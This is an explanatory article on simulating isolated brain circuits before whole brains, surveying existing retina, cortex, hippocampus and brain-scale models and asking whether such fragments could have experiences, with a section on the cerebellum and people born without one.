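# Emulating isolated neural circuits before whole brains: do fragments stay below the threshold for experience?

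## What does it mean to emulate part of a brain before the whole?

Whole-brain emulation aims to copy a brain into a computer closely enough that the program works the way the brain does. Researchers would map the brain's cells and connections, record how the cells behave, and build a model that reproduces their activity. As of 2025, nobody had come close in a mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of people working directly on the problem at under 500 worldwide. The more faithful models cover very small animals, such as a roundworm or a fruit fly, or pieces of larger brains. Simulations approaching the scale of a human brain have run on large computer clusters, but they used simplified biophysics and served as feasibility tests.

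One way to emulate a large brain is to simulate parts of it first, such as a retina or a block of cortex, and join them later. This order is ethically attractive because, if the parts are too simple to feel anything, researchers can do much of their learning on systems that cannot suffer and put off the hard moral questions until they join the parts.

### Simulation and emulation

In their 2008 roadmap for the field, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished simulation from emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style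 and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

An emulation can reproduce a circuit's causal dynamics at different levels of detail. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point that sums its inputs and fires when the sum is high enough, or, in more detail, as a branching cable with different ion channels along its length.

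On the report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues also set minimum requirements for a brain emulation. It must cover almost all the neurons, use an accurate synapse-level connectome (a wiring diagram), distinguish cell types, use at least point neurons, and run on the timescale of neuronal spikes. The website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, though the figure for neurons in the report itself is 90%. Meeting these requirements makes a model a candidate but doesn't make it accurate.

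By this standard, no fragment is a brain emulation, however detailed. But the standard only defines the term "brain emulation". It doesn't tell us whether a fragment has experiences. A model of a cortical block can meet every requirement except coverage for the part of the brain it includes, and it is then reasonable to call it an emulation of that block.

### Why parts come first

Detailed data exist for only small parts of mouse and human brains. By 2025, the largest volume of mouse brain densely reconstructed at synaptic resolution was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain has some 70 million neurons in 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. The largest such human volume is also about a cubic millimetre, and proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording of neural activity is further behind. The best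 methods follow around a million neurons at once in mouse cortex, mostly too slowly to detect individual spikes.

Money is the other constraint on data. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the whole mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the automated tracing. Costs are falling. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sets the threshold budget at $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one, or about $14 and a little over $1 per neuron. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron.

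Computing power is a weaker reason than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues reckon 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron, for point neurons or neurons split into five compartments. A mouse brain then needs 1 to 2 terabytes, several times what the largest single graphics processor held in 2025, and a human brain needs petabytes. The 120,000 neurons of that cubic millimetre need less than 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has. (Models with realistic branching need far more.)

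For decades, physiologists have kept slices and other isolated pieces of nervous tissue alive in dishes, so a modeller can compare a simulated piece with a real one under the same conditions.

Emulation could also start with whole brains that are small. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves recommend complete emulations of the nervous systems of the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly before anyone attempts a mammal. This avoids fragments but produces complete emulated animals, and a person worried about suffering may well prefer to emulate a block of mouse cortex rather than a whole fish. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) describes a medical route that starts with neuroprosthetics, which replace a part inside a living brain, and ends with a prosthesis for the whole brain.

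Five structures come up constantly in this debate:

- The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, does some early processing of contrast and motion, and sends the result down the optic nerve. Little traffic comes back from the brain, so a retina in a dish can go on doing much of what it did in the eye.
- A hippocampal slice is a section, a few tenths of a millimetre thick, of the hippocampus, which the brain needs for forming new memories of events. The slice keeps some of the local circuit intact and survives for hours in an oxygenated salt solution.
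- A cortical column is a block of cortex, up to about a millimetre across, that spans all the layers. Modellers often treat it as a unit, though anatomists disagree about whether the brain does anything comparable.
- The thalamus is a relay and control structure deep in the brain. Most sensory signals pass through it on the way to the cortex, and the cortex sends a dense projection back. These two-way connections form the thalamocortical loop.
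- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Besides controlling breathing and heartbeat, it holds much of the arousal system, the group of nuclei that switches the brain between sleep and waking.

A fragment is a part of a nervous system, living or simulated, that runs without its normal connections to the rest. Examples include a retina, a brain slice and a cortical column. The thalamus and brainstem can be fragments too, but they matter mainly because a modeller would connect them to the cortex next, perhaps followed by a body.

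### What could go wrong for a fragment

A system has experience, or consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience, and sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence. In principle, a system might have experience without sentience, such as a dim experience of green that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) treats valence as one of several dimensions of experience, along with the scope of awareness and the intensity of desires and moods.

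Welfare risk is the chance that running a system makes things go badly for the system itself. Philosophers disagree about which properties make a being matter morally. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) observe in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that a broadly utilitarian view gives most weight to the capacity for pain and pleasure, and a broadly Kantian view to rational capacities. Since nobody expects a fragment such as a hippocampal slice to reason, nearly all the worry about fragments concerns valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state, which requires experience.

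The size of the risk also depends on how often the program runs. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. A researcher fitting a model may run a fragment many thousands of times with slightly different settings, and on this view a tiny harm per run would add up.

Starting with parts of a brain is reassuring if fragments lie below any plausible threshold for experience, and if welfare risk begins at an identifiable step of integration, such as connecting the cortex to a thalamus, a brainstem or a body.

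A single plausible theory on which an isolated column has experiences would refute the claim that fragments lack experience on any plausible theory, even if most researchers reject that theory. Bostrom and Shulman note that many existing theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems have some consciousness, though they add that the theories or the readings may be wrong. The claim therefore depends heavily on which theories count as plausible.

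Even if every fragment is safe, the claim that experience begins at an identifiable step could be false. Experience might emerge gradually as the parts are assembled, or each theory might imply that it begins with a different connection. A laboratory would then know that its columns were harmless and that its finished brain might not be, but it wouldn't know at what point to stop and ask for permission.

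### Can a simulation have experiences at all?

Any conclusion about experience in simulated fragments depends on this condition. The usual argument for it is functionalism, the view that a mental state consists in its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. If so, the material is irrelevant, and a program with the right organisation has the same mental states as the brain. Philosophers call the idea that different materials can support the same mental state multiple realizability.

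*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a short version of the argument from Tyler Bancroft. Bancroft argues that consciousness is a product of the brain, and that brain cells process the information. Since brain cells are physical systems, mathematics can describe them to any precision, and computers can solve the mathematics. He concludes that we must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. The conclusion has to be this modest because the premises show only that a computer can calculate what a brain would do. Going further requires functionalism, the view that a system which goes through the right causal steps thereby has the experience.

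A well-known thought experiment is meant to support that step. In it, a surgeon replaces your neurons, while you are unconscious, with artificial ones that do the same job. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* describes the intuition that on waking you could not tell which kind you had. Many people find this persuasive, but it assumes that if you can't tell the difference, there is none, which a critic of functionalism would dispute.

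The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is such a critic. In *Everything and More* (2022), he grants that functionalism is attractive for beliefs, because a state would hardly count as a belief if perception never caused it, it never combined with desires to produce behaviour, and it never served as a premise in reasoning. But experiencing something as green does not seem to consist in playing such a role, and he also doubts that functionalism extends to motivational states. He considers the possibility that experience depends on how neurons pass information between electrical and chemical formats, and on the specific hardware that does it. A copy of the wiring would then be far too coarse. He ends with some considerations in favour of a biological theory of consciousness.

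The objection has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the chemistry matters because it is further causal detail, so a model that includes it escapes the objection, and the most detailed simulated columns become the most worrying. In the stronger form, the physical material itself matters, so no program escapes. Biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to living tissue, leads to the stronger conclusion. Integrated information theory reaches it by a different route, holding that conventional digital computers are not conscious whatever they run.

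On the stronger view, neither a simulated fragment nor a complete emulation of a human brain could have experiences, so no step of integration inside a computer carries any risk. It would still be an open question whether living slices and lab-grown tissue could have experiences. For simulations, the question is whether a fragment could have experiences if we assume that some simulation could.

### Sandberg's principle

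Nobody can currently prove or disprove the condition, so Sandberg proposed a precautionary rule. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) treats the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain and judges the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume an emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. Under this rule, if a procedure would hurt a mouse, a researcher should act as though it could hurt the emulated mouse.

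Even someone who thinks functionalism is probably false can accept this as a precaution. It is attractive because it replaces a question about software, on which there is almost no evidence, with a question about animals.

To apply the rule to a fragment, we first have to decide what the original is. A model of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex reproduces the causal structure of a small block of tissue with its connections cut, not that of a whole mouse. The right comparison is therefore the same block of living tissue, active in isolation. Although a mouse very probably feels pain, the question for the model is what, if anything, that isolated block experiences.

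Simulated circuits are an imperfect match for isolated living tissue. Living tissue in a dish usually falls quiet or into an abnormal rhythm because it lacks input, and modellers commonly compensate by feeding simulated neurons an artificial current or random spikes. A simulation driven this way corresponds to living tissue under equivalent stimulation, which may behave quite differently from tissue left alone. An inaccurate model's activity may resemble nothing in the original, in which case the comparison with living tissue sets no upper limit on what the model might feel. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might lead to brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Koene lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical issues.

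### Enabling and constitutive roles

A simulation without a brainstem may still be conscious if the artificial current does what the brainstem would have done. Damage to the brainstem's arousal nuclei can abolish consciousness, but Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) explain in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* why this doesn't show that a cortex without a brainstem has none. Subcortical structures might only put the cortex into a suitable state, which some other cause, such as electrochemical stimulation, could also do. In the same way, lightning can start a forest fire without being part of the burning, and a cigarette could have started the same fire. Alternatively, subcortical activity might be a component of the neural basis of consciousness, in which case no substitute cause would do.

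Bayne and colleagues distinguish a causal and a constitutive sense of "enabling factor". From here on, an enabling part is one that causes experience and could be replaced by another cause, while a constitutive part is part of what experience consists of.

They apply the distinction to islands of awareness, their term for experience in a neural system with no sensory input or motor output. If the subcortical contribution is constitutive, a surgically disconnected hemisphere cannot be such an island, but a whole brain kept alive outside the skull could be one, provided its cortical and subcortical activity worked together. If the contribution is merely enabling, the disconnected hemisphere remains a candidate.

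In a simulation, a modeller can make cortical neurons behave as they do in a waking animal by setting one number, the level of background drive, without building a brainstem. If the brainstem only enables experience, the risky step might be a quick change to that number, made long before anyone connects a simulated brainstem to the cortex. An ethics rule that applied only to new anatomy would not cover that step. If the brainstem is instead part of what constitutes experience, changing the drive achieves nothing on its own, and the modeller has to reproduce the brainstem's own dynamics.

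The answer may also differ between structures. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem activating systems and the midline nuclei of the thalamus may be merely causal, since they adjust how excitable the cortex is. They suggest that the higher-order thalamic nuclei and perhaps the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex) may be constitutive, since they bind distant cortical areas together. A structure could also play one role for experience and another for valence. For example, something else might be able to wake the cortex in place of the brainstem, even if the brainstem is an irreplaceable part of what makes pain unpleasant.

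## Which isolated circuits have been simulated, and what do they leave out?

Modellers have simulated pieces of the retina, the hippocampus and the cortex, and since 2024 they have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The models differ mostly in how much of each neuron's internal activity they simulate and in what replaces the signals the rest of the brain would send.

### Retina, hippocampus and cortex

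Retina models are the simplest. A physiologist keeps a retina alive in a dish, projects flickering images or films onto it, and records spikes from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. The modeller then adjusts a set of mathematical filters until the program, given the same images, predicts the same spikes. The model's stages need not correspond to the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, so it usually simulates the retina's output without emulating the retina itself. Activity in these models runs one way, from the image to the nerve, except that some versions let neighbouring ganglion cells influence each other.

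Cortex is harder to simulate in isolation because a cortical neuron gets most of its input from other cortical neurons. In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a column model that other groups have since reused. It covers the cortex beneath roughly a square millimetre of surface at full density, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population in each of four layers. Each neuron is a point with a single voltage, which drifts back toward a resting value and moves up or down as spikes arrive. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike and resets the voltage. Most very large simulations use this type of model neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Random background spikes replace input from the rest of the brain, and a modeller can add a volley of spikes from the thalamus. The column settles into irregular firing at low rates that differ between layers.

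A larger model of the same type covers 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, with a square-millimetre patch for each. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran it with 4.13 million neurons, about 130,000 per patch, and 24.2 billion synapses. They chose a state in which its activity resembles that of a resting, lightly anaesthetised monkey. Each simulated second took about 15 seconds to compute.

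The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne put far more detail into each cell. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes its model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's somatosensory cortex, from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections between them. Connected neurons usually touch at several places, so there are 37 million synapses. Each neuron has a branching shape and its own mix of ion channels.

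This circuit is a composite that no single rat ever had. Markram and colleagues recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices. They could classify 2,052 of them by shape and reconstructed 1,009 digitally. They then copied those shapes with random variations, packed the copies into the volume at measured densities, and used an algorithm to place synapses where branches came close together, within limits set by experiments. For a few rare cell types without a usable reconstruction, they used a shape from a neighbouring layer, and they left out two types in layer 6. The wiring is statistically similar to a rat's, but Zanichelli and colleagues require an accurate wiring diagram for an emulation, so the column isn't quite an emulation even of the block of tissue it models.

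The simulated column can produce synchronous activity, in which neurons fire together in waves, or asynchronous activity, in which they fire more independently, with a sharp transition between the two. Researchers later enlarged the circuit and ran it for longer. *Topology of synaptic connectivity constrains neuronal stimulus representation* describes 900 seconds of activity in 219,422 neurons, during which the researchers repeatedly presented eight patterns of thalamic input.

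The mouse visual cortex model built by Yazan Billeh and colleagues is roughly similar in size. The Allen Institute's *Scientists recreated part of the mouse brain on a computer* (2020) puts it at 230,000 cells and describes how its builders showed it films. They made one version with branching neurons and another with neurons reduced to points. In both, a set of filters replaces the eye and the visual thalamus, turning the film into spikes that the model cortex receives. The cortex sends no signals back to the filters.

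The Blue Brain Project's *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones* lists a community-built, full-scale model of the entire CA1 region in rats, one of the main stages of the hippocampal circuit. Armando Romani and colleagues published the model in 2024. Its main input comes through reconstructed fibres from the neighbouring region CA3. It also includes some effects of acetylcholine, a chemical that changes how excitable neurons are. Romani and colleagues used the model to study theta rhythm, a slow oscillation that living rats show when they explore.

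### One step of the Blue Brain column

The column runs in NEURON, a widely used simulator that divides each cell into short compartments and tracks the voltage in each. For a compartment $i$ the membrane equation has this general form:

$$C_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\sum_k g_{i,k}(V_i - E_k) - \sum_s g_{i,s}(V_i - E_s) + \sum_j g_{ij}(V_j - V_i)$$

The left side is the compartment's capacitance times the rate at which its voltage changes. The first sum on the right is current through ion channels, where $g$ is how open the channels are and $E$ is the voltage they drive the compartment toward. The second sum is current through synapses, and the third is current from neighbouring compartments in the same cell.

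NEURON's default time step is 0.025 milliseconds, which makes 40,000 steps per simulated second. A step goes roughly as follows.

1. The program looks up which spikes are due to arrive. At each synapse concerned, it decides partly by chance whether the synapse releases transmitter. If it does, the synaptic conductance $g_{i,s}$ jumps up, and it decays over the next few milliseconds.
2. The program adds up the currents and solves for the new voltages. It has to solve a cell's compartments together, because each voltage depends on its neighbours.
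3. The channels respond to the new voltages. Each type has gates whose open fraction $m$ moves toward a voltage-dependent target at a voltage-dependent speed, $dm/dt = (m_\infty(V) - m)/\tau_m(V)$.
4. If the voltage at the cell body has just crossed a set level, the program records a spike and schedules its arrival at every target synapse, after a delay that represents travel along the axon.

Suppose a compartment with a capacitance of 100 picofarads is resting at −70 millivolts, and an excitatory synapse that pulls toward 0 millivolts opens a conductance of 1 nanosiemens. The current is 70 picoamperes, which raises the voltage by 0.7 millivolts per millisecond, or less than 0.02 millivolts in one time step. The neuron needs many such inputs close together before it fires. When it fires, sodium channels open each other in a chain reaction that drives the voltage up. In a point-neuron model,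 by contrast, the programmer writes the spike in as a rule.

This difference matters to anyone who thinks that experience depends on the causal detail inside cells, because the Blue Brain column reproduces some of that detail and the Potjans and Diesmann column almost none. But examining single steps of the simulations won't show whether either column could feel anything. Each step calculates voltages, and a description of a living neuron at the same level of detail would also contain nothing recognisable as pain. Any relevant differences lie in how the neurons are connected and what drives them.

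### What replaces the missing brain

The Blue Brain modellers gave their neurons realistic numbers of synapses from nearby cells. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* explains that the 211,712 neurons in an enlarged version still lack most of their synapses, because in a rat those come from regions outside the model.

To compensate for the missing input, the modellers inject a fluctuating conductance into every cell body, independently for each neuron. An algorithm adjusts its mean and variance for each layer and cell type until the network fires asynchronously at low rates and responds realistically to a brief touch on the whiskers. Because no two neurons share this noise, it replaces the amount of missing input but not its content.

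If the brainstem's role is only enabling, in Bayne and colleagues' sense, this noise may already fill part of that role. The modellers call their target state "*in vivo*-like", meaning like a living animal's, and they reach it without simulating a brainstem.

The thalamic input has more structure. In the original column, 310 virtual fibres carry spikes from the thalamus. One set of simulations in *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* replayed spike trains from 42 thalamic neurons, which other researchers had recorded in anaesthetised rats while textures moved their whiskers. So a model of hind-limb cortex received whisker signals from unconscious rats. This is reasonable for studying how the circuit responds, but it makes it hard to say what the column would perceive if it perceived anything.

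The circuit also stays active without these signals. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* describes a rebuilt version of the column that was later connected to a simulated thalamus. Before the two were connected, 48 of the column's 55 cell populations fired at physiologically normal rates with only tuned background input.

In June 2026 a further version of the column added some of the missing chemistry. Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems*, measured how densely fibres carrying acetylcholine, serotonin and catecholamines (a family that includes dopamine) run through this part of rat cortex. They then added the fibres to the model as straight vertical lines. Activating a fibre opens an extra conductance in nearby neurons, tuned to excite or inhibit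 them about as much as experiments suggest. The model leaves out the chains of chemical reactions that these substances trigger inside real cells.

The fibres were sparse but had a large effect. Simulated acetylcholine suppressed slow oscillations and desynchronised the network, much as acetylcholine does when an animal wakes. Dopamine and serotonin weakened slow delta waves, and serotonin also set off a faster theta rhythm. The model includes dopamine but has no reward system. In an animal, dopamine cells fire partly in response to outcomes that are better or worse than expected, whereas here the experimenter decides when to activate the fibres, and nothing that happens to the column affects them.

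### Networks the size of a brain

In November 2025 an American and Japanese team including Rin Kuriyama and Kaaya Akira presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. It included about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions, and ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku (University of Electro-Communications, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*, 2025). Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire, and a simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute.

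The Fugaku model is still a fragment, since most of a mouse's neurons lie outside the cortex. Arkhipov also said it lacks plasticity (lasting change in the strength of connections) and neuromodulators, and that its sensory input isn't very detailed. The simulated cortex was at rest in the run that the Allen Institute released as a film.

Earlier teams had matched the size of a mouse cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the C2 simulator ran a "mouse-scale" network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, then a rat-scale one of 58 million neurons, and eventually a model of cat visual cortex with 1.6 billion. The mouse-scale network had around 50 billion synapses, nearly twice as many as the Fugaku model, but it resembled a mouse cortex much less because its neurons had no branches and its wiring was far more generic.

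The same confusion surrounds the human-scale test on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the Jülich team had demonstrated a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and that it could run on JUPITER. Golosio and colleagues claim less in the technical paper. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons, just over 1% of the cortex's total, on 1,024 processors of an Italian machine called Leonardo. To estimate what larger networks would need, they had four processes each build its share of a much larger network, without the rest, and measured the time and memory used. No neurons fired in these tests, and the figure for JUPITER is extrapolated from the measurements.

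Even if someone ran it, the network would not be much like a cortex. It has no anatomy and only two kinds of neuron, excitatory and inhibitory. Each neuron receives 11,250 connections from neurons picked at random, possibly including itself. Golosio and colleagues sensibly use the network as a benchmark for their software.

In 2024, a Chinese group reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of synapses to 100 trillion on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It covers the whole brain, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion in the cerebellum, brainstem and other deep structures. It uses brain scans to set how many neurons go into each small block of tissue and how strongly the blocks connect. An earlier human-scale model covered only the cerebellum.

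Below the level of a block, the model generates connections at random. Feng and colleagues use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with random background input and draw the strengths and delays of the synapses from bell curves. To save memory, the program can use a random-number seed to regenerate the same targets each time a neuron fires, instead of storing the synapses. With a different seed, the same scans would yield a brain with the same large-scale anatomy but different connections between individual neurons. Because Feng and colleagues describe the same kind of microcircuit for every block, a brainstem block appears to differ from a cortical one mainly in its size and long-range links.

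CerebroSim meets the requirements of Zanichelli and colleagues for coverage, point neurons and spike-level timing, but it lacks the synapse-level wiring diagram they also require. Its 100 trillion synapses are drawn at random, so it cannot be an emulation of any particular brain.

### An inventory

In the table below, "recurrence" means that activity can loop back to neurons that helped cause it. "Reward or harm signals" are activity that indicates something good or bad is happening to the animal, such as firing in the nerve fibres that detect tissue damage.

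| Model | Recurrence | Thalamic input | Neuromodulation | Plasticity | Reward or harm signals | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina model fitted to recordings | Little or none | None (input is light) | None | None | None | None |
| Potjans and Diesmann column | Yes | Optional, one-way | None | None | None | None |
| Blue Brain column, 2015 | Yes | 310 fibres, one-way | None | Short-term only | None | None |
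| Blue Brain column, 2026 version | Yes | One-way | Simplified acetylcholine, dopamine, serotonin | Short-term only | None | None |
| Mouse visual cortex | Yes | One-way, computed from films | None | None | None | None |
| Rat CA1 | Yes, mostly through inhibitory cells | None (input from CA3) | Acetylcholine | Short-term only | None | None |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Yes | Little detail | None | None | None | None |
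| CerebroSim | Yes | Deep structures included, with generic cells | None | None | None | None |

"Short-term only" means that a synapse can weaken or strengthen for a fraction of a second after use and then recovers.

### What builders and critics have said about experience

The builders suggest that their models might help explain consciousness. The Allen Institute's announcement of the Fugaku run lists understanding cognition and consciousness among the uses of the virtual cortex, along with watching damage from Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy spread. It doesn't mention that the simulated cortex might itself be conscious, and neither do Feng and colleagues, who have brain disorders and virtual drug screening in mind. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, an essay by a builder of the Human Brain Project, compares the planned simulation to an enormously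 powerful flight simulator. That comparison treats the model as an instrument, and the question of whether it has a point of view doesn't come up.

Much of the public criticism concerns accuracy. Tangermann, citing New Scientist, quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex as saying that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". Arkhipov, who works in the field, also warns that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

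These remarks give good reason to doubt that CerebroSim has human experiences, but weaker reason to think it has none. A network that fails to copy any brain may still have whatever organisation experience requires, as the brains of unfamiliar animals presumably do, and nobody quoted here argues that point either way. Diesmann's view is a bigger problem for the plan to emulate parts first. He told New Scientist that large networks can do qualitatively different things from small ones. He was talking about behaviour, not experience, but if he is right, the fact that a small circuit does nothing worrying would be poor evidence about the same circuit at a thousand times the size.

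### What follows from the inventory alone

None of the models has a body or signals of reward or harm, and nothing in them registers a change in their situation as good or bad for them. This is the most reassuring fact in the table, since the worry is mainly about valence. But it would rule out valenced experience only if valence depends on such signals, and the table doesn't show whether it does.

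The models also lack lasting plasticity. Their long-term wiring does not change during a run, so no memory can outlast the activity itself. Any possible harm would have to occur during the run. Most runs so far have been short because computing is slow. The 900-second Blue Brain run is a long one, and an older simulation of 1.9 billion neurons that *Digital Twin Brain* describes took 41 minutes to simulate one second. Faster machines will remove this limit even if no one decides to remove it.

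Nearly all the simulated circuits are recurrent. Only the retina models come close to one-way flow, so a general argument that fragments are safe can't rest on a lack of feedback loops.

The models also don't form a sequence from a column to a whole brain, because the two successors from 2026 added different things. Colangelo and colleagues gave a small, detailed block of cortex some of the chemical signals that wake a brain, but none of the structures that send them. Feng and colleagues included a brainstem in CerebroSim, but built it from the same simple neurons as the rest of the model and left out those chemical signals. An ethics review triggered by adding a brainstem would therefore cover CerebroSim but not the Colangelo model.

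## What does the cerebellum show about neuron count and consciousness?

If large networks can do things that small ones can't, neuron count looks like a natural way to rank fragments by welfare risk. The best-known counterexample is the cerebellum, the tightly folded structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The argument has four steps:

1. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons.
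2. People born without a cerebellum are conscious.
3. A brain can therefore support experience without about four fifths of the usual neurons.
4. The number of neurons in a structure therefore doesn't settle whether the structure supports experience.

The third step shows that about 17 billion neurons can be enough for experience, if they are the right ones. To justify running a huge fragment, someone would instead need to show that a huge number of neurons can be insufficient for experience. The cerebellum is an example of this only if it has no experience of its own.

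### The count

*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports 69 billion neurons in a cerebellum of 154 grams and 16 billion in a cerebral cortex of 1,233 grams. Herculano-Houzel, Azevedo and other colleagues made these counts by breaking brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, staining the nuclei of neurons with a fluorescent antibody, and counting the stained nuclei in small samples. They had the brains of only four men, according to Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons*.

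Goriely (2024) questioned whether anyone knows the total number of neurons in the human brain, in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Lent (2025) defended the figure of 86 billion and the counting method, which he had helped to develop, in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The argument doesn't need an exact total. Herculano-Houzel cites older estimates of 101 billion neurons for the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion for the cortex, which also put about four fifths of the neurons in the cerebellum.

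Elephants are a more extreme case. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. The cerebellum contained 251 billion of them, leaving about 6 billion in the rest of the brain.

### People without a cerebellum

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital with nausea, dizziness and a walk that had been unsteady for more than 20 years. Her scans showed no trace of a cerebellum (agenesis is the failure of an organ to develop). She first stood unaided at 4 and walked unaided at 7, and she had never run or jumped. Her speech was unintelligible until she was 6, and she never went to school. She was married and had a daughter. Yu and colleagues found moderate motor deficits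 and mild mental impairment, but she could still report her experience directly, as she did when she complained of dizziness.

Lemon and Edgley (2010), in *Life without a cerebellum*, discuss two other people who each had only small remnants of the structure. One, H.C., was a manual labourer who died at 76 in 1939, and anatomists discovered his condition by chance when they dissected his body. Anatomy teachers came to tell a story that he had moved normally. Mitchell Glickstein attacked this as a myth in 1994, because every documented case of agenesis involved a profound deficit in normal movement. Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, added new information about H.C.'s health and work. As Lemon and Edgley read the evidence, H.C. did have a long working life, but a neurologist had noted slurred speech, a squint and trouble walking. An illness in his last nine years may have caused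 some of these problems.

The other person, H.K., was 59 when doctors scanned her head because of sudden hearing loss. She had never learned to read or write, she spoke with a slur, and she was clumsy with objects. She showed no sign of learning to blink in response to a cue, which animals need a cerebellum to learn. She had mild to moderate problems with planning, memory and attention, and she worked in an electronics workshop.

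Other people without a cerebellum do much worse. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with severe cognitive impairment. Many people with the condition die early, so the adults in the literature are survivors. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) call unimpaired agenesis a "neuromyth" and say that every well-studied case involved both motor and cognitive problems. It's therefore false that people do perfectly well without a cerebellum, but these impairments don't undermine the second step of the argument, since impaired people are still conscious.

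A brain that grows without a cerebellum may also organise itself differently. Lemon and Edgley point out that people with agenesis cope far better than adults who suffer sudden cerebellar damage, so those adults are a useful check. They stumble, slur their words and have trouble controlling their eyes, but they are plainly conscious and can take psychological tests, on which their deficits tend to be mild.

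### The wiring explanation

The cerebellum's wiring is the usual explanation for why it matters so little to consciousness. Signals enter along mossy fibres and excite granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons. Granule cells excite Purkinje cells, which inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, and the nuclei send the result to the rest of the brain. Purkinje cells also receive input from climbing fibres, which signal errors such as the slip of an image across the retina.

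Most of these signals travel in one direction. Granule cells don't excite each other, and the loops within the circuit run largely through inhibitory cells, which damp activity instead of sustaining it. The same small circuit repeats across the sheet in units called microzones, with few long connections between them. In the cerebral cortex, by contrast, excitatory neurons excite each other, both within a column and between distant areas.

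How much information the cerebellum's microzones exchange could matter because experience seems to be unified, as when you see a face and hear a voice as parts of one scene. If microzones exchange very little, a surgeon could destroy one and leave the others working much as before, and the cerebellum would be many small processors instead of one large system. Under theories that tie experience to feedback, or to how far a system is more than its parts (as integrated information theory does), that would be a reason to deny that the cerebellum as a whole is conscious, but not automatically a reason to deny that each microzone has some minimal experience of its own.

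The cerebellum's modules may not be fully separate. *Real-Time Simulation of a Cerebellar Scaffold Model on Graphics Processing Units* cites an imaging experiment by Michikawa and colleagues, who found all the microzones active at the same time and suggested that the cerebellum works as a whole. But shared input could also activate the microzones simultaneously, even with little exchange between them.

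A bigger weakness is that the cerebellum and the cortex differ in many ways besides feedback. Fiez and Stoodley note that the cerebellar cortex has three layers instead of six, that its main output is inhibitory, and that this output comes from a type of cell found nowhere else. Comparing the two structures can't show which of these differences matters for experience.

### A cerebellum on the K computer

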